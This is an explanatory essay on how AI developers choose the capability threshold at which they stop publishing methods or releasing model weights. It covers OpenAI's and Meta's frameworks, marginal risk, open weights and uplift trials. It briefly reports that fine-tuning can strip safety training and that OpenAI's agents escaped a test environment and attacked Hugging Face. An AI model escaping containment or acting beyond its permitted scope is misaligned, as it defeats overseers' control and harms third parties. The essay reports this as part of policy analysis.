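# Choosing the capability threshold at which an AI developer stops publishing or releasing

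## The plan to be open now and restrict later

Some artificial intelligence (AI) developers have planned to share their work freely while their systems are weak, and to share less once those systems could do serious harm. OpenAI, which later built ChatGPT, started with such a plan in 2015. The plan needs a switch point, the level of capability at which the developer stops publishing or releasing. The people who first argued for the plan gave fairly detailed reasons for switching at some stage but almost no indication of which stage.

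### What a developer can share

The models at issue are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training sets these weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training starts with pretraining. Developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes (for a language model, wrong guesses about the next fragment of text). Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Developers then refine this model, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Sometimes people judge the outputs, but in mathematics and programming an automatic check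 can do it. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training produces a very large file of numbers, called weights, and copying it costs almost nothing compared with making it. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. They can also change how it behaves by training it further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning.

A developer can share or withhold several things separately. It can publish its code, its training data, or a paper on its methods. It can put the weights online for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Or it can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests through an app or a programming interface. Below, "publication" means making methods and findings public, while "release" means making a model available to outsiders, whether as a download or as a service. A developer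 can do one without the other. For example, most models that people call open source are only open-weight, because their developers keep the training code and data private.

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted release options into six levels, from fully closed through staged, hosted and programmatic access to downloadable and fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) adds that even "downloadable" releases can include quite different sets of components, and that the risks and benefits depend on which are included. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, had earlier described openness more generally as "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees". He noted that even the most open laboratory of the time could have been more open, for example by running webcams in its offices around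 the clock.

If openness has many dimensions, a developer can restrict some and not others. Krakovna (2016) argued for this in *Clopen AI*. She considered papers and data both more useful to research and less dangerous to share than code, since outsiders struggle to rebuild a working system from a paper. By the same reasoning, weights are riskier still, because anyone who downloads them gets a finished model without paying to train it.

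### Why start open

Bostrom's case for early openness is mostly economic. Software and ideas are non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, so giving them away spreads existing techniques at very little cost. He expected only a small benefit from this, because much AI research was already public. The longer-term effect is less certain, because firms that cannot profit from their ideas may spend less on finding them, and a general rule requiring openness could slow progress. He thought a single laboratory that chose to be more open would probably speed up progress, at least in basic research, and that faster progress would do more good than harm in the short and medium term. Openness also helps with hiring, since researchers like to publish to build their reputations.

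Bostrom worries about the last stretch before someone builds an AI far more capable than people. If every developer has the same algorithms or even the same code, only computing power and data still separate them, and more of them will be close to the front. Suppose the mechanism for controlling such a system takes six months to design, build and test after the rest of the system works. A developer with a long lead can pause for those six months and stay ahead. In a tight race, the same pause lets a rival take the lead, and that rival may skip the safety work altogether. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one will skip it. A similar problem arises if the safe version of a system merely runs slower than the unsafe one (Bostrom's example is a hundred times slower).

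The benefits of openness come early and its main drawback comes late. In the version of the paper that *Global Policy* published in 2017, Bostrom therefore concludes that a project might start open and switch to closed development "at the appropriate time". He reasons that if dangerous AI is still reasonably far off, whatever a laboratory publishes today will have spread widely by the final stage anyway, so publishing it now does little to make the race closer then.

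Bostrom saw two difficulties with being open now and restricting later, and both seem serious. The first is that a developer that keeps the option of closing later cannot credibly promise to share later. The plan therefore loses much of the appeal of openness, since a main reason to want it was to stop a small group from monopolising the benefits of advanced AI. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had defended the project on that ground in 2015. The second difficulty is that openness may be hard to reverse, because a culture of sharing can take root or a developer can make commitments that it cannot easily back out of. In a note, Bostrom adds that if moving from closed to open is easier than the reverse, a project that begins open may give up a valuable option.

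The argument also depends heavily on the critical stage being "reasonably far off". It supports publishing results that will be old by the time that stage arrives, but not releasing a near-frontier model close to it. Openly released models are now close to the frontier. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. Bostrom's hypothetical six-month pause would use up half or all of that lead. The lead over the nearest closed competitor may well be smaller.

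### What OpenAI's founders wrote

OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015. Six days later, the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) criticized its plan to make its work available to everyone in a post titled *Should AI Be Open?* He imagined a careful Dr. Good who publishes the principles of advanced AI, then holds back to test for safety. A reckless Dr. Amoral can download them and go ahead at once, so the most careless person sets the pace. Alexander granted that this matters much less if AI improves slowly and stays easy to control. His argument assumed a "hard takeoff", a jump from weak to superhuman AI within perhaps weeks. He hoped that OpenAI's leaders had "a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly".

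On 2 January 2016 a correspondent sent Musk a link to the essay, and Musk forwarded it to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and leading researcher, replied in an email that is among the court exhibits collected in *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*. He summarised Alexander's scenario and seems to have accepted its logic. He wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment in the short and possibly the medium term. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

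The exchange became public because Musk sued OpenAI for, among other things, abandoning openness. OpenAI (2024) quoted it in reply to argue that Musk had never thought the mission required giving the technology away (the quotation in the main text stops just before the remark about recruitment). The lawsuit did not settle who was right about that, because a jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 without ruling on their merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

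Other emails in the archive show the same expectation. In November 2015 Sam Altman, another co-founder, proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, also a co-founder, drafted an answer for a magazine's fact-checker. He wrote that giving research away was the best approach for now, but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately.

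By 2018 the expectation had become public policy. OpenAI wrote in its Charter, a short statement of principles, that it was then publishing most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". The Charter does not specify a level of capability at which this would happen. It gives a more definite condition for another commitment, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. The Charter defines this as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical condition for triggering the promise is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

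### The four parts of a switch

A plan to switch has to specify four things before anyone can follow it, or check whether a developer has followed it:

- the line, which is the switch point itself, stated as a level of capability;
- the measurement by which the developer finds out that a model has reached the line. A result agreed in advance as the signal to switch is the trigger;
- the response, such as ceasing to publish methods, keeping weights private, limiting a service to vetted customers or shutting it down;
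- the time needed to respond, which covers the testing, the decision and the change itself.

Sutskever's email contains a response (share less of the science) and a very vague threshold ("closer"). Altman's bylaw gives the decision to the board but doesn't define what would compromise the safety of humanity. The Charter's sentence on publishing contains only a response. Its promise to assist a rival is the closest to complete, with a threshold, a response and a warning period. But someone still has to estimate the odds of success, and OpenAI left the specifics to case-by-case agreements.

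The lack of specifics is unsurprising in documents from 2015 to 2018, when the systems were nowhere near dangerous. Companies have since become more specific, and twelve published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. But the policy report *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release advanced models openly.

The parts also constrain one another. Suppose a developer needs four months to test a model, decide what to do and act on the decision, but models improve from the threshold to a dangerous level in three. Even if the measurement is accurate, the response will come a month late. The developer could work faster. It could also set a lower threshold to leave a safety margin, though it would then withhold some models that would have done no harm.

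### What a developer can undo

The choice of response affects where the threshold should be, because developers can reverse some forms of sharing and not others. A company that serves a model from its own computers can watch for misuse, block an account, repair a fault for every user at once or withdraw the model. If its threshold turns out to have been too high, it can correct the mistake, but it can't undo harm that has already happened, and competitors may already have used the model's answers to train their own models.

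A developer cannot withdraw open weights after releasing them. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a real obstacle for casual misusers, but a determined person can find a copy that somebody else has stored. The developer can release a safer version but cannot make anyone adopt it. Others can also remove the safeguards built into the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a small number of harmful training examples undid a model's safety training. Most users could not do this themselves, but one skilled team can do it and upload the result for everyone else.

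Published methods are just as hard to take back, although they take effect more slowly. A reader still has to reproduce the result and pay for the training run, which few can do at the frontier. A developer that stops publishing probably delays the spread of what it knows without preventing it, because ideas also spread when people change employers. Bostrom mentions the movement of staff and interns between companies as an important channel.

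A developer that plans to be open now and restrict later can reverse its policy, but it often cannot undo what it has already published or released. OpenAI could decide to publish no more papers and release no more weights, but the decision would apply only to what it still held. With open weights, a developer has to make the switch before it releases its first dangerous model, because it cannot recall the weights if the danger becomes clear only through the model's use.

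Tse and colleagues conclude that the capability threshold may need to be lower for open weights than for a hosted service, partly because a developer who releases weights for download cannot exclude any kind of user. They also argue that the developer of a hosted model can judge the system as it will run, with monitoring and refusals in place, while the developer of an open-weight model has to judge the most that a well-resourced outsider could get out of the weights by further training. They accept that the threshold for open weights could rise somewhat, because open models also help defenders and society may become better at absorbing a given capability over time.

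A developer can delay the irreversible step by taking the reversible ones first, much as OpenAI did when it released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019. Tse and colleagues describe a recent case, the release of GLM-5.3 by the Chinese company Z.AI. Z.AI co-wrote their framework, so this is partly a company's account of its own conduct. Z.AI cited the risk of misuse and first gave the model to vetted security partners, who tested it in controlled settings. It then offered wider access through a service. It published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations, and could have stopped the release at any point before then.

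## Drawing the line by capability, by risk or by what a release adds

A staged release like Z.AI's gives a developer several chances to stop, but the developer still needs a standard for when to stop. The standard can be a limit on harm, a description of what the model can do, or a list of disasters to which the model must not contribute. Whether a model crosses the line can depend on which standard the developer chooses. It also depends on the baseline, since a model that adds a lot to what people could do in 2021 may add very little to what they can do today.

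### Three ways to write the line

A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from other industries. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is considered unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

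The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. A one-in-10,000 chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people comes to 0.1 expected deaths, the same as a one-in-ten chance of a single death. Few people would treat those as equivalent. Regulators more often set several pairs of probability and severity values, at least for deaths, which lets them require larger accidents to be rarer.

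A capability threshold describes something a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. Developers can test for such an ability much more easily than they can estimate how many people will die. But Koessler and colleagues point out that risk also depends on how many malicious people there are, how capable and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. The danger from the same model can therefore vary from year to year and with how it is released.

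Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, uses outcome thresholds, which start from the disasters a developer wants to prevent. Meta lists these outcomes, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill. It then writes threat scenarios that could produce each outcome and tests whether a model would contribute to any of them. Meta argues that outcomes are a more stable basis for thresholds than capabilities, because the disasters worth preventing change little as AI develops.

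In practice, an outcome threshold looks a lot like a capability threshold with the reasoning stated. Meta cannot observe a model contributing to a disaster before it happens, so it lists "enabling capabilities" for each scenario, such as PhD-level proficiency in a relevant speciality, and tests for those. The main advantage is that outsiders can see why an ability matters and can object if the scenario looks wrong.

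Some laws use training compute instead. Koessler and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum both recommend compute only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

### From a limit on harm to a level of ability

Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers use a risk threshold to help set a capability threshold, and then base their decisions mainly on the capability threshold. In their method, the developer first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a threat model (they prefer the term "risk model"), which sets out the paths from the AI system to the harm. Finally, it works back along those paths to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit.

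The arithmetic is easiest to follow with invented figures. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights, and will accept adding at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Suppose ten groups a year would attempt such an attack with the model's help, and that the model helps with one difficult laboratory stage. A group that completes this stage still has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through everything else. For small probabilities, the added risk is roughly

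*R = n × q × u*

where *n* is the number of groups (10), *q* is the chance of getting through the other stages (0.001), and *u* is the rise in the share of groups that complete the laboratory stage. Setting *R* to the limit of 0.0001 gives *u* = 0.0001 / (10 × 0.001) = 0.01. The model may therefore raise the completion rate by one percentage point and no more. That is a capability threshold, and a developer could test for it by giving volunteers a harmless task of similar difficulty.

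The threshold depends heavily on the estimates. It rises to ten percentage points if one group a year would try, and drops to a tenth of a point if a hundred would. Probably nobody knows either *n* or *q* to within a factor of ten. For this kind of reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them. The Frontier Model Forum is also cautious, noting that aviation regulators can draw on accident data and well-understood failures, whereas AI developers have little history to go on and may face new kinds of failure.

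Even rough estimates have some use. A developer that measures biological and cyber risks in the same units can check whether it is equally strict about both. A limit fixed in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever it has built is acceptable, though Koessler and colleagues warn that it gives companies a reason to produce low estimates instead. In the example, a company eager to release could more than triple its threshold by arguing that three groups a year would try, rather than ten.

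They also found in 2024 that companies seemed to consider mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and much less how likely that harm was. Leaving out likelihood can make a threshold too strict. If the developer in the example ignored *n* and *q*, any detectable improvement in the volunteers' results would cross the threshold.

The 1 in 10,000 figure is a judgment that no calculation can supply. Whoever picks it has to weigh harms against benefits, decide how much to spend on reducing the risk, and choose how to treat uncertainty about all of this. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to make that choice. This seems right, since a company that sets its own limit is deciding how much risk other people will bear.

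### What crossing the line stops

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of capability it tracks. When announcing them, OpenAI said that High capability could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and that Critical capability could introduce "unprecedented new pathways". It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This definition provides only half of a risk threshold, because it sets the severity but not an acceptable probability.

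In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention once someone connects it to laboratory equipment.

Meta rates a model High if deploying it "could substantially contribute to any threat scenario". It rates a model Critical if merely continuing to develop it could do so, or if deploying it could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned form of release. A model uniquely enables an attack only if the attackers could not manage without it, so a model would not meet that test if a rival's were equally good, though it could still contribute substantially.

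The table sets out what each company has committed itself to do when a model crosses a line.

| Line | Training | Internal use | Hosted service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High in biology | Continues with stronger security | Continues | Waits for safeguards against misuse | Waits for the same safeguards, after a fresh assessment |
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | Continues with stronger security | Large-scale use waits for safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour | Waits for safeguards against misuse | Waits for the same safeguards, after a fresh assessment |
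| OpenAI, Critical | Halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Halts with development | Halts with development | Halts with development |
| Meta, High | Continues with tighter access to the weights | Continues | Waits until safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate or lower" | Waits for the same, tested against people who retrain the model |
| Meta, Critical | Continues only if safeguards bring the risk down | Depends on the same condition | Waits for the same reduction in risk | Waits for the same, tested against people who retrain the model |

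A developer whose model reaches any of the High thresholds can still release it after adding safeguards, so the real stopping point depends on how good those safeguards have to be. In Meta's biology example, the system should refuse or safely answer at least 80 per cent of a set of dangerous requests, and at least 40 per cent when testers use typical methods of attack. A system could therefore meet the standard while giving unsafe answers to 60 per cent of the requests made with those attacks, although Meta may raise the standard where the risk is greater.

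The same condition is much harder to satisfy for open weights. Meta assumes that anyone who downloads a model may train it further, which can undo its safety training. If a company can't make a model's refusals survive such training, it has no obvious way to bring a High model down to moderate. OpenAI also requires strong security to protect the weights of a High model from theft, and publishing those weights would make the security pointless. Both sets of conditions seem to come close to forbidding the open release of a High model, though neither company does so explicitly.

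Older frameworks rely on similar adverbs. According to Koessler and colleagues, Anthropic's 2023 policy was to look for capability improvements that would "significantly increase the risk" past an unacceptable level. By mid-2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published capability thresholds, mainly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI has since stopped tracking persuasion and made nuclear and radiological capabilities a subject for research.

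The responses that OpenAI and Meta attach to their thresholds cover security, safeguards, deployment and development, but they don't include an instruction to stop publishing methods. This is odd because Sutskever's email and OpenAI's Charter were mostly about publishing less.

OpenAI's Critical line had an early test in August 2026, when *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was then preparing. On its face, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already pointed out that OpenAI had not specified any. The company had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical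 level.

OpenAI paused parts of its work gradually rather than halting it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Some training and testing of Astra continued under stricter isolation and monitoring, while a significant number of other tasks waited until OpenAI could move them to the new environments. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. The partial pause is defensible, since OpenAI had found only that the model *might* be Critical, and it wrote new controls as it went. But a developer that decides how to respond to a crossing only after it has possibly happened has left the response part of its switch unfinished.

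### "Novice" and "substantially" in a borderline case

In a hypothetical test, volunteers with biology degrees but little practical experience attempt a harmless task that stands in for the laboratory stage in the earlier example. Five per cent complete it with the search engines and textbooks of 2021, and 10 per cent complete it with the new model. None completes a further set of tasks that stand in for the later stages.

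OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so these volunteers probably count as novices, but a person with no scientific training may not. Meta writes of people with "low or moderate skill", which could include both. The choice of volunteers may decide the result. Complete beginners might gain nothing because they can't follow the model's advice, and experienced biologists might gain little because they already know it. A developer that tested only those two groups could miss the people the model helps most.

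It is also unclear whether the help is substantial. The completion rate has doubled, but the increase is only five percentage points. OpenAI's High threshold requires help that enables novices to create a known threat, and these volunteers have not come near to that. Meta's scenario is about people who acquire enough ability to succeed at "complex chemical or biological workflows", and the laboratory stage might itself be such a workflow. The model could quite possibly be below OpenAI's threshold and above Meta's.

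On the invented figures above, five points is five times the limit if ten groups a year would try, and half the limit if only one would. The word "substantially" stands in for estimates like these. A company can use the word without making the estimates, which leaves outsiders little to check.

Both companies back their wording with somewhat more precise tests. OpenAI sets scores in advance that suggest a model may have crossed a line, and Meta compares results with the level it thinks would remove an existing obstacle for attackers. Neither company treats the results as final. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews all the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can reject. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the level. So in a borderline case, employees of the company that wants to release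 the model decide whether it has crossed the line.

When a definition doesn't settle whether a model has crossed the threshold, it can help to presume that it has. In cybersecurity, Meta provisionally rates a model High once it does well enough on simple tests, and will not deploy it until harder tests are complete. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" wording had much the same effect. In the biology case, such a rule would treat the model as over the line until the developer could show otherwise, which would delay some harmless models.

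### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

The borderline model adds much less if the volunteers in the comparison group can use today's AI. Suppose models already free to download raise the completion rate from 5 to 9.5 per cent. The new model then adds half a percentage point, which is under the one-point limit.

This added amount is the model's marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) brought the idea into the debate with *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argued that critics should judge an open model by the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models and older tools such as web search. The argument is a useful corrective because a demonstration can look alarming even when the model gives an attacker little more than a library book would.

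The test can miss a large total increase when developers apply it repeatedly and update the baseline each time. Suppose ten developers in turn release models that each add half a percentage point to the completion rate. Every release passes because it adds less than one point to the rate that the previous release made possible. Together they raise the rate from 5 to 10 per cent. A single model that added all five points would have failed, because its increase would be five times the limit.

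If an attacker can already download an equally capable model, a developer that withholds its own loses the benefits of release and prevents no harm. This argument is hard to fault for a single release decision, but it depends on what is already available being truly equivalent, and developers may be too ready to assume that it is. A rival's hosted service, with monitoring and refusals, does not give an attacker what downloadable weights would, and even a slightly better model adds something. Each release also becomes part of the baseline that the next developer will point to, so ten companies can each be right that they made little difference while the danger grows.

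OpenAI and Meta both avoid part of this problem by fixing the baseline. OpenAI compares a novice who uses the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Meta includes an outcome only if people with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI" could not achieve it. The borderline model adds all five points on either comparison, regardless of a rival's release last month.

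A fixed baseline becomes stricter in effect over time. A model that is ordinary in 2030 might still be far above the 2021 baseline, and a developer would have to withhold it or guard it heavily even if similar models were widely available. OpenAI addresses this by keeping the capability threshold where it is and allowing some change in the safeguards. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" while sharing information to support that claim.

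These conditions are stricter than simply pointing to what competitors do, and the public acknowledgement would at least let others object. But they don't remove the problem, because OpenAI would still be applying the marginal test, judging the increase in overall risk after its rival had already raised that risk. And if every company adopted the same clause, each could reduce its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer. Scott Alexander raised a similar worry in 2015, arguing that under full openness the most careless person sets the pace.

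A limit on total risk would deal with the accumulation more directly. The UK nuclear limit applies to the whole risk from a plant in a year, so an operator can't add a little each month and claim that every addition was small. In an AI example from Koessler and colleagues, the limit instead applies to each system, which must not raise the chance of a certain cyberattack by more than some number of percentage points. A regulator could add up the increases from all models since a fixed date and count them against a shared budget. This would be difficult to administer and would require someone with authority over all the developers, because one company can't stop its rivals from using up the budget.

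The US government faced a related question in 2026. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that President Trump signed an executive order on 3 June calling for a framework to test advanced models before release. Under the resulting scheme, companies can voluntarily submit models for a government review of up to 30 days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found that the framework excluded open models and did not clearly define state-of-the-art AI. Officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering including open weights. Eight days later, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, WIRED reported a plan to include them once open models reach frontier-level capabilities.

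The frontier can serve as a switch point only if it is defined as a fixed level of capability. The same newsletter cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. If an open model must match the best closed model of the day, it may never qualify, however dangerous it is, because closed models will have improved by the time it catches up. If the government instead names a particular closed model and keeps it as the standard, open models should reach that level within about half a year, and every later one will qualify too.

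### Whether open weights need a lower line

Tse and colleagues argued that open weights may need a lower capability threshold than a hosted service. We can estimate how much lower with the earlier formula. If a company that hosts the model can detect and block nine out of ten of the groups that try to misuse it, only one group a year gets useful help, and the limit on the rise in the completion rate goes from one point to ten. With the same risk threshold, the capability threshold for open weights is therefore a tenth of the threshold for a hosted service. The borderline model, which raises the completion rate five points above the 2021 baseline, could run as a service but should not be released for download.

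OpenAI and Meta achieve something similar by making the test harder rather than lowering the threshold. OpenAI treats a plan to release weights as a reason to reassess a model, and expects its testers to try fine-tuning it. Meta trains a model further on the dangerous subject to estimate the most that anyone could get out of the model.

A harder test measures what outsiders can do to the weights, but not the loss of monitoring or the developer's inability to withdraw the model if the test was wrong. A developer that uses the harder test should therefore still lower the line somewhat for open weights, though by less than tenfold if the tenfold figure already partly reflects how easy it is to remove safeguards.

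How much the lost control matters probably varies between kinds of harm. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, contrasts software with biology. Anthropic's model Mythos was good at finding flaws in software, and organisations such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used a private version to repair theirs before attackers could exploit them. A few weeks' head start may have been all they needed. Defences against biological harm, such as vaccines, stockpiles and resilient infrastructure, take far longer to build. If open models follow closed ones by four to seven months, that gap may be enough to patch much important software but would help little in developing a vaccine. This suggests a lower threshold for biology.

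The strongest objections to a lower line come from people who think openness makes everyone safer. A letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August concedes that modified versions of open weights are hard to trace or reverse, but it opposes a ban. When attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and rehearse attacks, and many teams examining an open model will find more of its faults. Closed models can also be breached, be misused or fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and if everyone relies on a few of them, each one is a single point of failure.

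An incident in July 2026 supports part of this argument. According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI's own agents escaped a supposedly secure test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Keeping the weights private did not make those systems safe, but OpenAI could still pause them, which it could not have done with copies on other people's machines.

The argument about defenders is less convincing as a case for *open* weights. Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks got what they needed through private access. The developer chooses who gets that access, so it may leave out a small hospital or a volunteer software project. But a broader access programme could include many such defenders without also giving the model to attackers. It is also unclear whether equal access would favour defence. The newsletter reports that Michael Dalton, in a talk about OpenAI's investigation, said that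 fully automated attacks were already real and that nobody had yet given a comparable demonstration of automated defence.

*Beyond the Binary*, the policy report from February 2026, proposes tiered release as a middle way between the two positions. Under tiered release, how widely a developer may share a model depends on the developer's evidence of safety, so it does not have to make a permanent choice between open and closed. Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 followed much the same pattern. A developer that adopts the proposal still needs a capability threshold for each tier.

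### A line for methods

A published method is harder to place on the same scale, because it has no capabilities of its own to test. Its danger depends on how much sooner it lets other developers build a model that crosses the line. That depends on how far behind they are, whether they have the computing power to use the method, and whether they would have found it anyway. A paper that closes a two-month gap between careful developers may matter little, but it could matter a lot if it helps a developer with no safeguards or takes away the months that a leading company needs for safety work, as in Bostrom's example.

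Suppose a developer lets an outside evaluator examine internal data on how much AI is speeding up the developer's research. The evaluator's report would help the public judge how soon dangerous capabilities may arrive, but its most informative evidence might also show rivals how to get the same speed-up. The developer could publish the estimate of the speed-up and withhold that evidence, though readers would then have no way to check the estimate.

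The AI self-improvement category in OpenAI's framework is the closest thing to a published threshold for such a decision. A model is High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. It is Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. Findings about how to reach either level seem like natural ones to withhold. However, the only specific safeguard OpenAI lists at High is stronger security. That might prevent theft of the model, but it doesn't help researchers decide which results to leave out of a paper.

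There is a case for setting a lower line for publishing methods than for offering a hosted service, since a developer can't take back a published finding. But most findings about AI are harmless or useful, including those that help outsiders check a company's safety claims, and a low line would block many of them. A developer could consider what each finding contains as well as how capable its models are. It might, for instance, continue to publish how it tests for dangerous abilities but withhold a technique that makes training much cheaper.

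Commercial interest complicates any such rule. A technique that would help a reckless developer would also help an ordinary competitor, so a company has both a safety reason and a business reason to withhold it. OpenAI allows itself to redact its published test results to protect intellectual property or safety. Meta may redact its reports to protect trade secrets, and promises to explain its reasons as far as it can without creating undue risk. Readers can't tell which motive explains a particular redaction. An outside evaluator that sees the evidence before the company redacts it can at least judge what other readers have to take on trust.

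## Testing whether a model has crossed the line

Testers can't score a model against a phrase such as OpenAI's "meaningful counterfactual assistance", and they can't test for it directly, because that would mean asking novices to make a pathogen. They instead set harmless tasks that resemble parts of the dangerous task. Someone at the company then has to decide what the results imply about the ability named in the threshold.

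### From a phrase to a verdict

Testers start from a threat model. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025, it considered people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make and use a biological weapon. Anthropic concentrated on the difficult steps most likely to stop an amateur, and measured how much the model helped compared with the tools available in 2023.

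The harmless stand-ins for those steps are called proxy tasks. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify the safety of their systems, lists what has to be true before failure on such tasks shows that a model is too weak to be dangerous. In slightly simplified form:

- a red team (people who play the attacker) has found the ways to cause the harm, and is about as good at this as real attackers would be;
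- a model that cannot do the proxy tasks could not carry out any of those plans;
- the model fails the tasks even after the developer has trained it to do them, and such training reliably brings out whatever ability is there;
- the model will go on failing for as long as it is in use, even if people modify it.

The last condition is especially demanding for open weights, which stay in use indefinitely and which anyone can retrain.

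The cheapest proxies are sets of questions that a computer can mark. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found that such benchmarks made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological tests, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Their quality varies. Ho and Berg think fairly well of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. Expert virologists average only 22.1 per cent on it, even on questions in their own specialities. Other benchmarks look more like a science quiz. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends this kind of test as much cheaper and easier to repeat than laboratory studies, and as a help in ruling abilities out. (SecureBio, a non-profit, wrote the virology test.)

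A human uplift trial comes closer to measuring the ability that the threshold describes. It measures "uplift", or how much a model improves what a person can do, by giving one group the model and another group only ordinary tools. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with internet access got about 5 per cent of computer-based biology tasks right, while novices who also had language models got over 17 per cent. Novices with the models often performed near or above the level of human experts.

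Answering questions about a procedure is different from carrying it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public trial of its kind, run in a real laboratory. Novices, some using language models and some not, attempted five tasks that represent the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Earlier hands-on studies had ten or fewer participants or lasted only a short time. Ho and Berg warn that even laboratory trials could overstate or understate what an attacker could do. The task may be too easy, or the organisers may supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, but a real attacker might have more time and determination than a volunteer.

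Small effects are also hard to detect. In the invented example in the previous section, a model could raise the share of people who complete a laboratory stage by at most one percentage point. If *a* and *b* are the completion rates without and with the model, a trial needs roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*b* − *a*)²

people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. A rise from 5 to 10 per cent takes about 430 people per group. A rise from 5 to 6 per cent takes about 8,100, which is far beyond any trial that a developer is likely to run before a release. Developers can manage with fewer people if they grade each attempt on a scale instead of counting successes, but then they have to guess how a partial score translates into a chance of success.

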